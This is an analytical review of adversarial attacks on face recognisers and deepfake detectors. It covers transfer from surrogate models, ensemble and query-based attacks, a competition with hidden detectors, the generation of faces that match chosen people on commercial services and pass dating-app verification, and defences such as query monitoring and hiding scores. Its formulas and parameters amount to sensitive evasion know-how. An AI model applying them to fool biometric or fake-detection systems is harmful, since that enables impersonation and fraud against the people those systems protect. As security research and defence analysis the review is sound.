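Participants in these experiments cooperated fully. They stood where the researchers asked, pulled down their hats or held a phone to their mouths. Many of the models were open, and the eyeglass and hat attacks used the models' parameters. Even recent papers aimed at practical use don't always report results from a camera. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) presents patches designed to be easier to deploy, but its impersonation rate of 27% comes from patches that software pasted onto celebrity photos.

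A guard would probably notice painted chevrons, a sheet of glass or a portrait under coloured light. *Adversarial Camouflage* acknowledges that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

Many doors and payment terminals have no guard, though. Cao and colleagues used the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to survey 40 people who said they worked in industry. Of these, 78% judged attacks that make visible changes, such as patches, makeup and coloured light, more harmful in practice than attacks that add faint noise, and 98% judged the visible attacks easier to carry out. Half said that customers had already reported problems with such attacks.

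These answers are opinions and don't show how often attacks happen. The respondents were anonymous, and before answering they saw descriptions and success rates of the attacks, including AdvColor, which they rated the most threatening. Their reasoning is still plausible for an unattended terminal, where a cheap lamp and a printed photo may be a more realistic threat than a perturbation that takes expertise to compute. An attacker can also easily make repeated attempts there. Sharif and colleagues note that the two weakest impersonations, which worked about once in six tries, might be enough against a system that does not limit attempts.

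## Do attacks work on models the attacker has never seen?

A forger usually can't obtain the detector that a social network uses, but can train or download a different one as a surrogate, compute a perturbation on it and hope the perturbation also fools the network's detector. Whether it does depends mostly on how closely related the two models are. In recent tests on deepfake detectors, perturbations computed on a single surrogate, chosen without regard to the target, succeeded 7% to 20% of the time on average. Attacking several surrogates at once often works much better, but most entries with published results in a 2025 competition still failed against detectors the organisers had kept hidden.

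### What makes a perturbation transfer

Detectors trained for the same job tend to rely on some of the same traces, so a change that hides those traces from one model can hide them from another. But a perturbation also exploits quirks of the surrogate model, which don't help against other models. Techniques that improve transfer are all designed to make the perturbation depend less on those quirks.

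Momentum carries earlier gradients over into each new step. If g is the gradient at the current image, the software computes

gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + g / ‖g‖

and moves each pixel value in the direction of the sign of gₜ. The factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Directions that recur from step to step add up, while directions that appear only once have little effect. Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MIG-COW*, found that momentum raised the average success rate on two hidden detectors from 4.0% to 6.3%. It also raised the rate on the surrogates themselves from 58% to 91%, so part of the gain may simply come from a better optimiser.

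Random resizing changes the size and position of the image before each gradient is computed, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), but the random changes stand in for differences between models instead of the effects of a printer or camera. A related technique blurs the gradient, which makes the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts.

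A feature-level loss targets the numbers inside the surrogate instead of its final answer. Let h(x) be the output of one of its intermediate layers. The attacker might then

maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖

in the hope that other networks have learned similar features, even if they combine them differently. StatAttack, described earlier, also works on features, but it moves those of the fakes towards those of real photos.

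The attacker can also average the loss over several surrogates. With M surrogates whose parameters are θ₁ to θ_M, and y as the correct label, the objective is to

maximise (1/M) · [L(x + δ, y, θ₁) + … + L(x + δ, y, θ_M)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

A change that misleads one surrogate but makes another more accurate adds little to this average, so the optimiser favours weaknesses that the surrogates share.

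None of the simpler techniques is enough when the surrogate and target are very different. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on three convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and tested them on a vision transformer. Each attack combined the three surrogates by averaging. With a budget of 8/255, momentum succeeded on 6.8% of low-quality fakes, random resizing on 3.8% and gradient blurring on 15.1%.

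### Early tests on competition-winning detectors

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2021) studied how attacks transfer between four video detectors from the top three entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Each detector crops the face with its own software, so a perturbation computed for one detector's crop is slightly misaligned in another's.

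The researchers altered 100 fake videos to pass as real and 100 real ones to pass as fake, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. A plain attack always worked on the detector it was computed for. On a different detector, it flipped 38% of correct labels on average, with rates from 12% to 94% across the twelve pairings. When the attack also averaged over random shifts, resizing and noise, the average rose to 61%. However, the average maximum pixel change also grew, from about 2/255 to 3.4/255, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

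Plain perturbations computed on a detector from NTech Lab fooled an XceptionNet detector on 66.5% of videos, but those computed on the XceptionNet detector fooled NTech Lab's on only 12.5%. NTech Lab's detector was harder to fool and needed perturbations about twice as large, which may be why they transferred better.

Neekhara and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that can be added to every frame of any video. The pattern computed on NTech Lab's detector fooled the other three detectors on 75% to 94.5% of videos. At a magnitude of 40/255, it was easier to see than the frame-by-frame perturbations, but a person with no technical knowledge could reuse it.

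The four detectors differed in their networks, face-finding software and training, so these tests show that transfer varies a great deal but not which of these differences matter.

### Which surrogates work: a test of 60 detectors

Mamede and colleagues separated some of these influences by training 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (main network architectures), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers. Each had been pretrained either to classify ImageNet photos or to recognise faces. It was then trained to detect face swaps, reenactments, edited faces, wholly synthetic faces or all four.

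The researchers altered 2,000 fakes to fool each of 60 detectors, using AutoAttack and CW-EOT, which combines the Carlini-Wagner loss with EOT as described earlier. They then tested the altered fakes on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. With a budget of 8/255, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. CW-EOT requires the fake to pass by a margin and under small random distortions, which probably helps it transfer, but the researchers didn't test these two requirements separately.

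The table shows how many percentage points higher the attack success rate was when the surrogate and target models shared a property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training fakes | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Only the broad type of network | +3.7 | +7.1 |

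AutoAttack's success on an unseen detector depends most on whether the attacker's model has the same backbone, while CW-EOT's depends more on what the two networks learned in pretraining. Under CW-EOT, the average success rate was 33% between detectors pretrained on faces and 27% between detectors pretrained on ImageNet, but only 6% or 12% between the two groups, depending on the direction. Training a network to detect fakes evidently doesn't erase the sensitivities it acquired in pretraining. Many developers start from the same public networks, so an attacker who guesses the right one has an advantage even without access to the finished detector.

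Sharing some training data doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer well between detectors. CW-EOT attacks transferred fairly well, at rates of 24% to 34%, between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and those trained only on swaps, reenactments or synthetic faces. The rate was only 13% to 14% between detectors trained on all four kinds and those trained only on edited faces, even though the combined training set included edited faces. No group of detectors consistently made better surrogates. For example, neither direction of transfer between transformers and convolutional networks was reliably better.

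The averages above describe an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly and submits one image. Mamede and colleagues also measured success over many attempts, counting an image as a success if any version of it fooled the target, whichever attack and surrogate had produced it. The success rate was 96.37% when every other detector could serve as a surrogate, and still 64.48% after the researchers excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or had been trained on all the fakes the target had seen.

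Mamede and colleagues describe the best-of-many figures as upper bounds. For a target trained on one kind of fake, the stricter rule leaves 30 surrogates, and so 60 versions of each image. An attacker can't tell which version will work without some response from the target. Even if each of the 60 versions had only an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work for 70% of images. The stricter rule also allows surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which helped more than any other shared trait under CW-EOT.

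The detectors were only moderately accurate on mixed fakes. Their average AUROC was 0.753 on a test set with all four kinds, and 0.626 when the images came from a different collection. Those trained on one kind of fake averaged 0.931 on that kind. The attack success rates exclude fakes that a detector missed before the attack, but a weak detector may catch many others only narrowly, so a small change to the image could be enough to fool it. Better detectors might resist transfer more. However, DUMB, another benchmark from 2026, also found that attacks remained effective when both the model and the training dataset changed.

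### Averaging over surrogates: the RAID benchmark

RAID, the benchmark by Eddoubi and colleagues, shows how much an attacker gains by averaging over several surrogates. It contains 216,000 adversarial images, made by applying three attack methods at three budgets to 4,800 real photos and 19,200 pictures from four text-to-image models. The main results use PGD and an average over seven surrogate detectors, including retrained versions of CNNSpot (the convolutional detector in several earlier experiments) and UnivFD (which relies on CLIP's general visual features).

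RAID's attack success rate is not a share of images. It is the relative drop in AUROC:

ASR = 100 × (AUROC before − AUROC after) / AUROC before

The attack alters both real and fake images, so the AUROC can fall to 0, which corresponds to an ASR of 100%. If the attack reduces a detector from near-perfect ranking to chance, the ASR is only about 50%.

The following table shows the ASR for four of the detectors at a budget of 16/255. In the last row, all seven detectors except the target serve as surrogates.

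| Surrogate | CNNSpot | UnivFD | ConvNeXt detector | Patch detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 100% (white-box) | 7.3% | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| UnivFD | 5.5% | 100% (white-box) | 21.6% | 28.6% |
| Six other detectors | 73.5% | 86.5% | 78.2% | 54.7% |

Perturbations computed on a single surrogate model transferred mostly within the same family of networks. Those computed on any of the three CLIP-based detectors reduced the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6% but hardly affected CNNSpot. This fits Diao and colleagues' finding that perturbations computed on CNNSpot rarely got fakes past UnivFD.

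Averaging over six surrogates removed most of that barrier. The ASR on the seventh detector ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%, with a mean of 81.7%. One well-chosen surrogate can still do better. Perturbations made with a modified version of CNNSpot had an ASR of 99.3% against CNNSpot, compared with 73.5% for those made with the six surrogates. But an attacker who uses the ensemble doesn't need to know which family the target belongs to.

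Most of the targets in this test were closely related to one of the six surrogates. The patch detector, which judges small squares of 9 × 9 pixels and is unlike the others, was the most resistant. The similarity between most targets and the surrogates may partly explain why the attack was less effective on nine further detectors that were not used to create the images. At 16/255, the ASR was 12.6% to 27.7% on four that Eddoubi and colleagues built on existing networks. It was 20.0% to 24.9% on three independently published detectors, AIDE, Effort and DDD, but 62.9% on DDA and 81.1% on OmniAID. Random noise with the same limits reduced the AUROC of the original seven by 9.8% to 15.9% on average, depending on the budget. The attack had no larger effect than that on three of the nine new detectors.

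The stronger RAID images are also visibly altered. Their average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals is 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe the changes as imperceptible. A better attack method can partly make up for a smaller perturbation limit. In the test with one detector held out, the Common Weakness Attack, designed for ensembles, reached a mean ASR of 85.7% at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for PGD. At 32/255 the two were about equal.

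None of these images was optimised to survive processing. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack success rate on the CLIP-based detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. It had less effect on the convolutional detectors.

Eddoubi and colleagues also submitted images to two commercial detectors, Sightengine and Hive. At a threshold of 0.5, Sightengine caught 66% of the unaltered fakes and none of the adversarial ones. Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%. The test used only 50 pairs of fakes, so Hive's drop was eight images. The test shows that perturbations computed on open models can affect commercial services, but it is too small to measure how often they succeed.

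### A competition with hidden detectors

The AADD-2025 challenge tested transfer under stricter conditions, because participants had no access to two of the four detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen teams each had to alter 1,403 fake images, made by GANs and diffusion models, so that the four detectors would label them real. The organisers supplied two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and revealed the others only for the final evaluation. Those were a vision transformer and a DenseNet that examined the frequencies in an image instead of its pixels.

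A fake earned points for each detector it fooled, equal to its SSIM to the original:

score = sum over detectors and images of SSIM × (1 if the detector says "real", otherwise 0)

The highest possible score was 5,612. A team that fooled both known detectors every time, without visibly changing the images, could get close to 2,806 even if its attacks never worked on an unseen detector. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679.

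The winning team, MR-CAS, altered the fakes inside a diffusion model. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* that their software first runs Stable Diffusion's denoising process backwards for one or two steps. This inversion yields internal coordinates from which the model can rebuild almost the same picture. The attack then adjusts those coordinates until the rebuilt picture fools the surrogates, using momentum, random image changes and a sum of the surrogates' losses. A text description of the image helps preserve its content.

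The team called Safe AI came second with an ensemble of gradients. Its score matches that of the version of MIG-COW that Seo and colleagues submitted, so this was almost certainly their entry. For each surrogate, their method averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the fake, which is meant to capture what the model computes and not how its designers built it. It then combines two directions:

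g = β · g_shared + (1 − β) · g_specific

The shared direction is the average over all surrogates. The specific direction captures what that average leaves out, so that the attack also accounts for a surrogate that responds differently from the rest.

Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), whose team RoMa placed third, guessed in *Team RoMa@ AADD-2025* that the hidden detectors might include common architectures. They therefore trained their own vision transformer and EfficientNet as additional surrogates to guide the noise. They changed the low-quality images only faintly, to protect the similarity score. For the high-quality images, they allowed stronger noise and used random resizing to improve transfer.

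The published results of two of these teams show how little their images transferred:

| Entry | ResNet-50 (known) | DenseNet-121 (known) | Transformer (hidden) | Frequency DenseNet (hidden) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG-COW, as submitted | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 0.92 |
| MIG-COW, without extra surrogate | 100% | 99.9% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 0.91 |
| RoMa | 98.6% | 98.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.93 |

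RoMa's images fooled the hidden transformer only 45 times in 1,403 attempts, even though the team had correctly guessed its architecture. Göller and colleagues suspect that differences in training were the cause, because the hidden detectors were also trained on an additional collection of real faces. The results of Mamede and colleagues support this explanation. The stronger noise transferred a little better, and 40 of the 45 successes came from high-quality images.

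Adding more surrogates doesn't always improve transfer. Seo and colleagues added a public transformer to their ensemble, but it recognised only about 70% of the competition's fakes. Without it, MIG-COW's average success rate on the hidden detectors rose from 5.6% to 7.2%, and its score would have been 2,747, enough to win. Plain PGD and momentum transferred slightly better with the extra surrogate, so the effect depends on the attack.

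Battiato and colleagues say MR-CAS and Safe AI both transferred better, even to transformers. MIG-COW's 1.5% on the hidden transformer doesn't support this for Safe AI. The claim is more plausible for MR-CAS, although Pei and colleagues give no success rates for the hidden detectors. The organisers report SSIM values between 0.74 and 0.93 for the top three teams. The other two teams averaged 0.92 and 0.93, so the 0.74 probably belongs to MR-CAS. To score 2,740 at that similarity, its images needed about 3,700 successes, of which at most 2,806 could have been on the two known detectors. That leaves roughly 900 successes on the hidden detectors, or about a third of the attempts on them.

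If this estimate is right, the winner's images transferred several times more often than those of its closest rivals, but the changes to them were more noticeable. The scores did not reflect this difference because the scoring rule gave almost the same total to faint changes that fooled two detectors and larger changes that sometimes fooled four.

### Later attacks on the competition images

*MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined momentum, gradient blurring, random resizing and several surrogate models. The attack didn't use the target's gradients, but its images fooled a ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and a DenseNet-121 98.8% of the time. However, it made two versions of each image and used the target's outputs to help choose between them, so these rates don't measure transfer alone. When Korgialas and colleagues tested the method without this feedback on a vision transformer, it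 succeeded on only 6.1% of low-quality images.

The paper's own method, ARMOR++, succeeded on 44.3% of the same images and on 32.1% of high-quality images. AutoAttack's version of PGD, the best of the methods without AI agents, reached 19.6% and 14.9% respectively. In ARMOR++, a vision-language model picks out suspicious areas of the face, and a language model adjusts the settings of five kinds of attack, which the software then blends. One of the five works on frequencies, and another shuffles and rotates blocks of the image when it computes gradients.

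The comparison favours ARMOR++ because its budget could rise from 8/255 to 16/255 when progress stalled, while the other methods had to stay at 8/255. The reported similarity scores also make its result hard to interpret. ARMOR++ fooled every surrogate on every low-quality image with an average SSIM of about 0.98, but the 44.3% of images that fooled the target transformer averaged 0.69. If the same altered images had been used against both, the overall average could be no higher than 0.86, even if all the rest were perfect copies of the originals. Korgialas and colleagues must therefore have used different versions for the surrogates and the target, but they describe an attack that chooses its final image without any feedback from the target.

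The surrogates and targets also had more in common than those in the competition. All five were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same fakes. With 200 fakes from another collection, the success rate on the transformer was 30.5%.

### Transfer between face recognisers

Most of the success rates given earlier for altered face photos involve unseen recognisers. Attacks on face recognisers use a feature-level loss, computed on embeddings, because the layer that identified people in training has been removed. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, found that attacks on features transferred better than attacks on the identity labels used in training. They also switched off random parts of the surrogate during the attack, so that one network behaved like a varied group of networks. They used this method to alter photos from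 Labeled Faces in the Wild and released the results as a public test set, TALFW. These images fooled four commercial services that the attackers had not queried.

*ReFace* (2022) used a generator network to produce the perturbation in one pass. In transfer attacks, it reduced the accuracy of Amazon's face search from 82% to 16.4% and of Microsoft's face verification from 91% to 50.1%. The companies may have since replaced the models behind both services, so these results may not apply to the current versions.

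The dodging tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that the size of the perturbation and the choice of surrogate matter for recognisers too. The small camera test by Leonenkova and colleagues, described earlier, is newer evidence that patterns computed on open recognisers can affect a commercial product.

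## What can an attacker do who sees only a system's answers?

An attacker who can send images to the target and read its answers doesn't have to rely on transfer, because the answers can guide the search. The number of images needed depends mainly on what the system returns. Many online services return a similarity score or a probability that the image is fake, while a phone or door only unlocks or stays locked. In 2019, an attack that used only yes-or-no answers needed thousands of queries for each face photo. By 2025, researchers could match an artificial face to a chosen person on a commercial service after one batch of 100 comparisons, because the service returned scores.

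### Following a score

Researchers call an attack score-based if it uses the numbers a system returns, and decision-based if it uses only the final answer. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a score-based attacker has a limit on the number of queries as well as on the size of the perturbation. The attack fails if the margin is still positive when the attacker reaches the query limit.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two ways to use a score. The attacker can estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the image and watching the score:

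estimated gradient = average of u · (J(x + μu) − J(x)) / μ over random directions u

Here J is the score the attacker wants to raise, such as the similarity to another person, and μ is a small step size. Each query shows how steeply the score rises or falls in one direction, and the average points roughly in a direction that raises the score. The attacker can then take a step as in PGD and repeat the process. A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, so measuring the slope for each one would take about that many queries per step. Random directions give a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. Hussain and colleagues' black-box attack on video detectors, described earlier, used this method.

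The other approach is random search, which needs no gradient. The software makes a random change to the image, keeps it if the score for the correct answer falls, and discards it otherwise.

### Walking along the boundary

When a system answers only yes or no, an attacker can't easily tell which small changes to a photo are helping, because almost all of them leave the answer the same. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that already gets the wrong answer and gradually make it look like the attacker's photo.

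For dodging, the starting image can be random noise, which matches nobody. For impersonation, it is a photo of the target person. The software moves this image towards the attacker's own photo in steps, and undoes any step that makes the system stop giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. The image soon reaches the decision boundary, where another step straight towards the attacker's photo would change the answer. The software then tries sideways steps along the boundary to find places where the image can move closer to the photo.

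The altered image fools the system throughout the attack, and extra queries only make the alteration less visible. Papers on these attacks therefore usually report the size of the alteration after a given number of queries instead of a success rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls this the most realistic kind of attack because it requires the least information, but notes that it often takes up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

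### A faster search for face recognisers

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, reduced that number with an evolutionary search. If x is the attacker's photo and x′ the current altered image, each query tests

candidate = x′ + z + μ(x − x′)

where z is random noise and the last term pulls the image towards the original photo. The candidate replaces x′ if it still fools the system and is closer to x.

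The pull toward the original photo is essential because, among thousands of pixel values, a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to the photo's direction and so takes the image further away. Dong and colleagues prove that without the pull, the number of tries needed for one successful step grows at least as fast as the square of the number of values, other things being equal. The software strengthens the pull when more than one in five recent tries succeed and weakens it when fewer do.

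The search also makes larger random changes to values that moved in earlier successful steps. It changes only one value in 20 at each step, favouring those that have helped before. Finally, it draws the noise on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 points and enlarges it to fit the photo, which cuts the number of values to search from 37,632 to 6,075.

The coarse grid reduced the error most. In dodging tests on ArcFace with 10,000 queries, learning the size of the changes reduced the mean squared error by about 10%, and choosing which values to change reduced it by another third. The grid then cut the remaining error by about 80%. A 15 × 15 grid was too coarse and left larger changes in the photo.

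The table compares the method with three earlier ones in impersonation attacks on ArcFace, using 500 pairs of photos from LFW. It gives Dong and colleagues' mean squared errors as a typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk along the boundary | 36.1 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
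| Measuring the distance to the boundary | 32.3 | 21.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Estimating the hidden score | 77.8 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Evolutionary search | 12.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The evolutionary search does far better than the other two methods at 5,000 queries, but the random walk nearly matches it by 100,000. The third method does badly because it must estimate each score from how often noisy copies of the image pass, and one step can take more than 1,000 queries.

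Dong and colleagues found that in verification, impersonation needed slightly smaller changes than dodging on all three recognisers they tested. This may be because photos of two strangers start closer to the threshold than two photos of the same person. In identification, where the target has to outrank everyone else in the gallery, dodging needed smaller changes.

Dong and colleagues also attacked a commercial face verification service from Tencent. The service returned a similarity score, but they used only whether it exceeded 90. With at most 10,000 queries for each of ten pairs of photos, their attack typically changed the image by about 13 brightness levels, compared with about 33 for the two best earlier methods. The 13-level change was eight times what the attack needed on ArcFace with the same number of queries. Ten pairs are too few to tell how much the result would vary from face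 to face.

### A match without a search

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, avoid the step-by-step search. They generate a new face that the recogniser matches to the target person even though the two look different, for example in gender.

Kim and colleagues' method uses the geometry of embeddings. Embeddings of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, usually in 512 dimensions. Kim and colleagues propose that faces sharing an attribute, such as gender, fill a smaller sphere within it, much as the equator is a circle on the surface of a globe. Just as any city has a nearest point on the equator, any person's embedding has a nearest point on the sphere of, say, female faces. The attacker finds this point by projecting the embedding onto the smaller sphere, then uses a generator to turn it into a picture of a face.

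The attack works if the projected point is close enough to the target for a match. Suppose the large sphere has d dimensions and the smaller one k. The squares of the d numbers in an embedding of length one add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. The projection keeps k of these numbers, after a suitable rotation of the axes, and the cosine between the embedding and its projection is the length of the part it keeps. Therefore

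average of cos² = k/d

With k = 128 and d = 512, the expected cosine is about √(128/512) = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. A recogniser with a threshold of 0.342 (70 degrees) would report a match. Nearly every random target would match, because cos² averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of only 0.027, and the match fails only if cos² falls below 0.117.

An earlier calculation showed that a single random direction has almost no chance of landing within 70 degrees of a given face. But a sphere with 128 dimensions extends in so many directions that some point on it is nearly always within that angle. Real embeddings are not random, which helped the attacker in Kim and colleagues' tests, where spheres built from real faces came closer to the targets than the formula predicts.

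The evidence that attributes form such spheres is weaker. Kim and colleagues combined the main directions of variation among faces with the same attribute and checked whether the resulting pictures still showed that attribute. The pictures mostly did for gender and ethnicity, but less reliably for young children and people in hats. With one of the three generators, almost every picture looked like a white man. The attack needs only an approximate sphere, so its success doesn't prove the geometric claim.

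### What one batch of scores reveals

The attacker can't see the target's embedding inside a commercial system, but the only information about the target needed for the projection is its similarity to a set of reference faces. Kim and colleagues prepared 100 such faces and asked the service to compare the target's photo with each of them. They then used the scores and their own models to generate the new face. They chose all 100 comparisons in advance.

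They tested this on CompareFaces, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. By default it reports a match at a similarity of 80% or more, though developers can change the threshold. An attempt counted as successful if the service matched the new face to the target and assigned it the intended gender, which always differed from the target's.

| Target photos | New face | No queries, 80% threshold | 100 comparisons, 80% threshold | 100 comparisons, 99% threshold |
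|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 48.0% | 91.5% | 6.0% |
| LFW | Female | 23.8% | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 93.9% | 13.7% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 91.0% | 12.3% |

The scores made the most difference on FairFace, a more ethnically diverse collection, where faces made without queries almost never matched. The table shows results for the better of two face generators. With the other, success rates were 67% to 84% at the default threshold and at most 3.3% at the stricter one.

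Success rates were even higher on photos of 500 celebrities: 92.0% to 99.2% at the default threshold and 8.6% to 41.0% at the 99% threshold. It is unclear whether the new faces would also match other photos of the same people. Kim and colleagues report a separate test of this, but all its numbers are identical to those from the original test, which suggests a copying error.

The count of 100 also excludes the comparisons that Kim and colleagues first had the service make between the reference faces, to correct for overlap among them. This takes 4,950 comparisons if each pair is sent once, but an attacker only has to do it once and can reuse the results for any target. Without the correction, the best success rate in the table falls from 93.9% to 69.3% at the default threshold, and from 13.7% to 0.4% at the stricter one.

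Results on Tencent's current service were mixed. For new faces meant to look white, using the scores raised the success rate from zero to 72.9% on FairFace but lowered it from 91.6% to 81.8% on LFW. Kim and colleagues do not explain the drop.

### Verified profiles with another face

Kim and colleagues also generated faces from their own selfies and used them as profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The accounts passed the apps' live face checks and received verification badges, although the person in front of the camera differed from the profile picture in visible traits such as gender. Kim and colleagues call the attack partially effective on Tinder and don't say how many attempts they made on any of the apps.

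A Stanford researcher had already used a GAN to get altered photos past verification on two dating apps, according to Biometric Update's *Dating apps aren't that hard to fool with altered biometrics* (2022).

Kim and colleagues don't mention warning any of the companies, and none of the companies appears to have replied publicly. Amazon had given general advice on thresholds years earlier, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photos. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, defended the default threshold of 80% for general uses but advised at least 99% for law enforcement.

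### Spotting repeated queries

Operators can look for attacks by storing recent queries and flagging accounts that keep sending nearly identical images. This method is well suited to catching the evolutionary search, which sends thousands of slightly different versions of one photo. A limit on failed attempts would stop the search even sooner, because it adjusts itself so that about four in five attempts fail.

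Neither measure is likely to catch Kim and colleagues' attack, because the reference faces all look different and low similarity between two strangers is normal. Flagging any photo that is compared with many others would also flag ordinary searches through a staff directory. A monitor might do better to look for the reference set, because an attacker who reuses the preparation has to send the same 100 faces for every new target.

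An app's query limits also don't apply to queries sent elsewhere. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Amazon's face recognition software. Kim and colleagues obtained their scores directly from AWS and then used the finished pictures on the dating apps, which would have logged only a new user with a profile picture.

### Hiding or blurring the scores

If a service returns only yes or no, an attacker cannot estimate gradients in the usual way or carry out Kim and colleagues' attack as published. The evolutionary search would still work, but it takes thousands of similar queries, which are easier to detect, so hiding scores and monitoring queries complement each other. The provider itself has to hide the scores, because an app that hides them gains little if anyone can buy the same scores from the provider.

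Hiding scores would also protect the people whose faces are in the system. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, Kim, Tan and colleagues reconstructed a person's face from the scores of a fixed set of comparisons. But legitimate customers use scores to set their own thresholds. Kim, Paik and colleagues add that hiding them might conflict with the right to an explanation under European Union law, though they cite no provision that requires a numerical score.

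Rounding scores hides the tiny differences that gradient estimation relies on, so the attacker has to make larger changes to see any effect. It may do less against a batch of 100 comparisons. If the service returned plain cosines and the reference faces were all at right angles to one another, the expected cosine between the target and the new face would be 0.44 with k = 100. Rounding every score to two decimal places would hardly change this, and rounding to one would leave about 0.37, still above a threshold of 0.342. But commercial scores are not plain cosines. In two examples from Kim and colleagues, AWS gave unrelated faces scores of 1.01% and 1.70%, so rounding to whole percentages could remove much of the useful information, though they did not test this.

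A service can also add random noise to its scores. *Random Logit Scaling* randomly rescales them instead, which need not change the system's decision. This does not hinder decision-based attacks, and an attacker may be able to average out random changes by repeating queries.

### Stricter thresholds and live checks

A higher threshold forces the attacker to use more reference faces. An expected match requires the number of reference faces, k, to be at least the number of dimensions, d, times the square of the threshold. With 512 dimensions, the attacker needs about 60 reference faces at a threshold of 0.342 and 128 at 0.5. However, a higher threshold also makes the system reject more genuine users.

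Kim and colleagues therefore trained a prototype recogniser to place photos of the same person closer together, which allows a higher threshold. It matched only 2.5% to 15.5% of the generated faces to their targets, compared with at least 96.7% for two standard recognisers. The threshold can't explain all of this improvement. It was between about 0.3 and 0.4, and by the formula, even a threshold of 0.4 requires a minimum of only 82 reference faces, while the attack used 100. The training probably also made the prototype's embeddings less like those of the attacker's own model.

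Protection against small perturbations does not necessarily help. One recogniser in the tests had a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size could not alter its decision, but the attack still succeeded against it 76% to 91% of the time because the guarantee doesn't cover a completely new face.

Live checks, or presentation attack detection, make it harder to pass by holding a generated picture up to a camera. They don't help when the fake is the reference photo. Tinder's check uses a video selfie to confirm that a real person is present and that their face matches the profile photos, according to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real*. In Kim and colleagues' test, the person was real and present, so only the face comparison could have exposed the fake. Tinder's system also looks for the same face on several accounts, which could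 stop one person from verifying many fake profiles. An app could block fake reference photos more directly by taking the profile picture during the live check.

### Query attacks on deepfake detection services

Hussain and colleagues showed that query attacks can fool deepfake detectors, but they tested only detectors they ran themselves. It is still an open question whether such attacks work on commercial detection services. The RAID benchmark tested two of these services, Sightengine and Hive, but it used images computed on other models and did not adjust them to the services' answers. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) leaves query attacks out of its tests because they often need too many queries to be feasible in practice.

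The closest parallel comes from watermark detectors, which look for a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) treats such a detector as an online service and tests attacks that use its scores as well as attacks that use its yes-or-no answers. A deepfake detection service that returns a probability would give an attacker the same kind of feedback as those scores. Kim and colleagues' shortcut doesn't work on deepfake detectors, because it needs a system that compares two faces, and a deepfake detector judges one image at a time.

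## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Most defences stop many attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, but they are much less effective against attackers who know about it. Some also make a system less accurate on ordinary photos or cause false alarms, and several need far more computing.

### Attackers who know the defence

A website might blur every photo before running its deepfake detector. The blur may disrupt a perturbation computed on the detector alone, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation and look for a perturbation that survives. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Until a defence has withstood one, there is little evidence that it works.

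Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, compared the two situations. If M is the recogniser alone, M* the recogniser with its defence, and L the error that the attacker wants to increase, then

attacker unaware of the defence: maximise L(M, x + δ)

attacker aware of the defence: maximise L(M*, x + δ)

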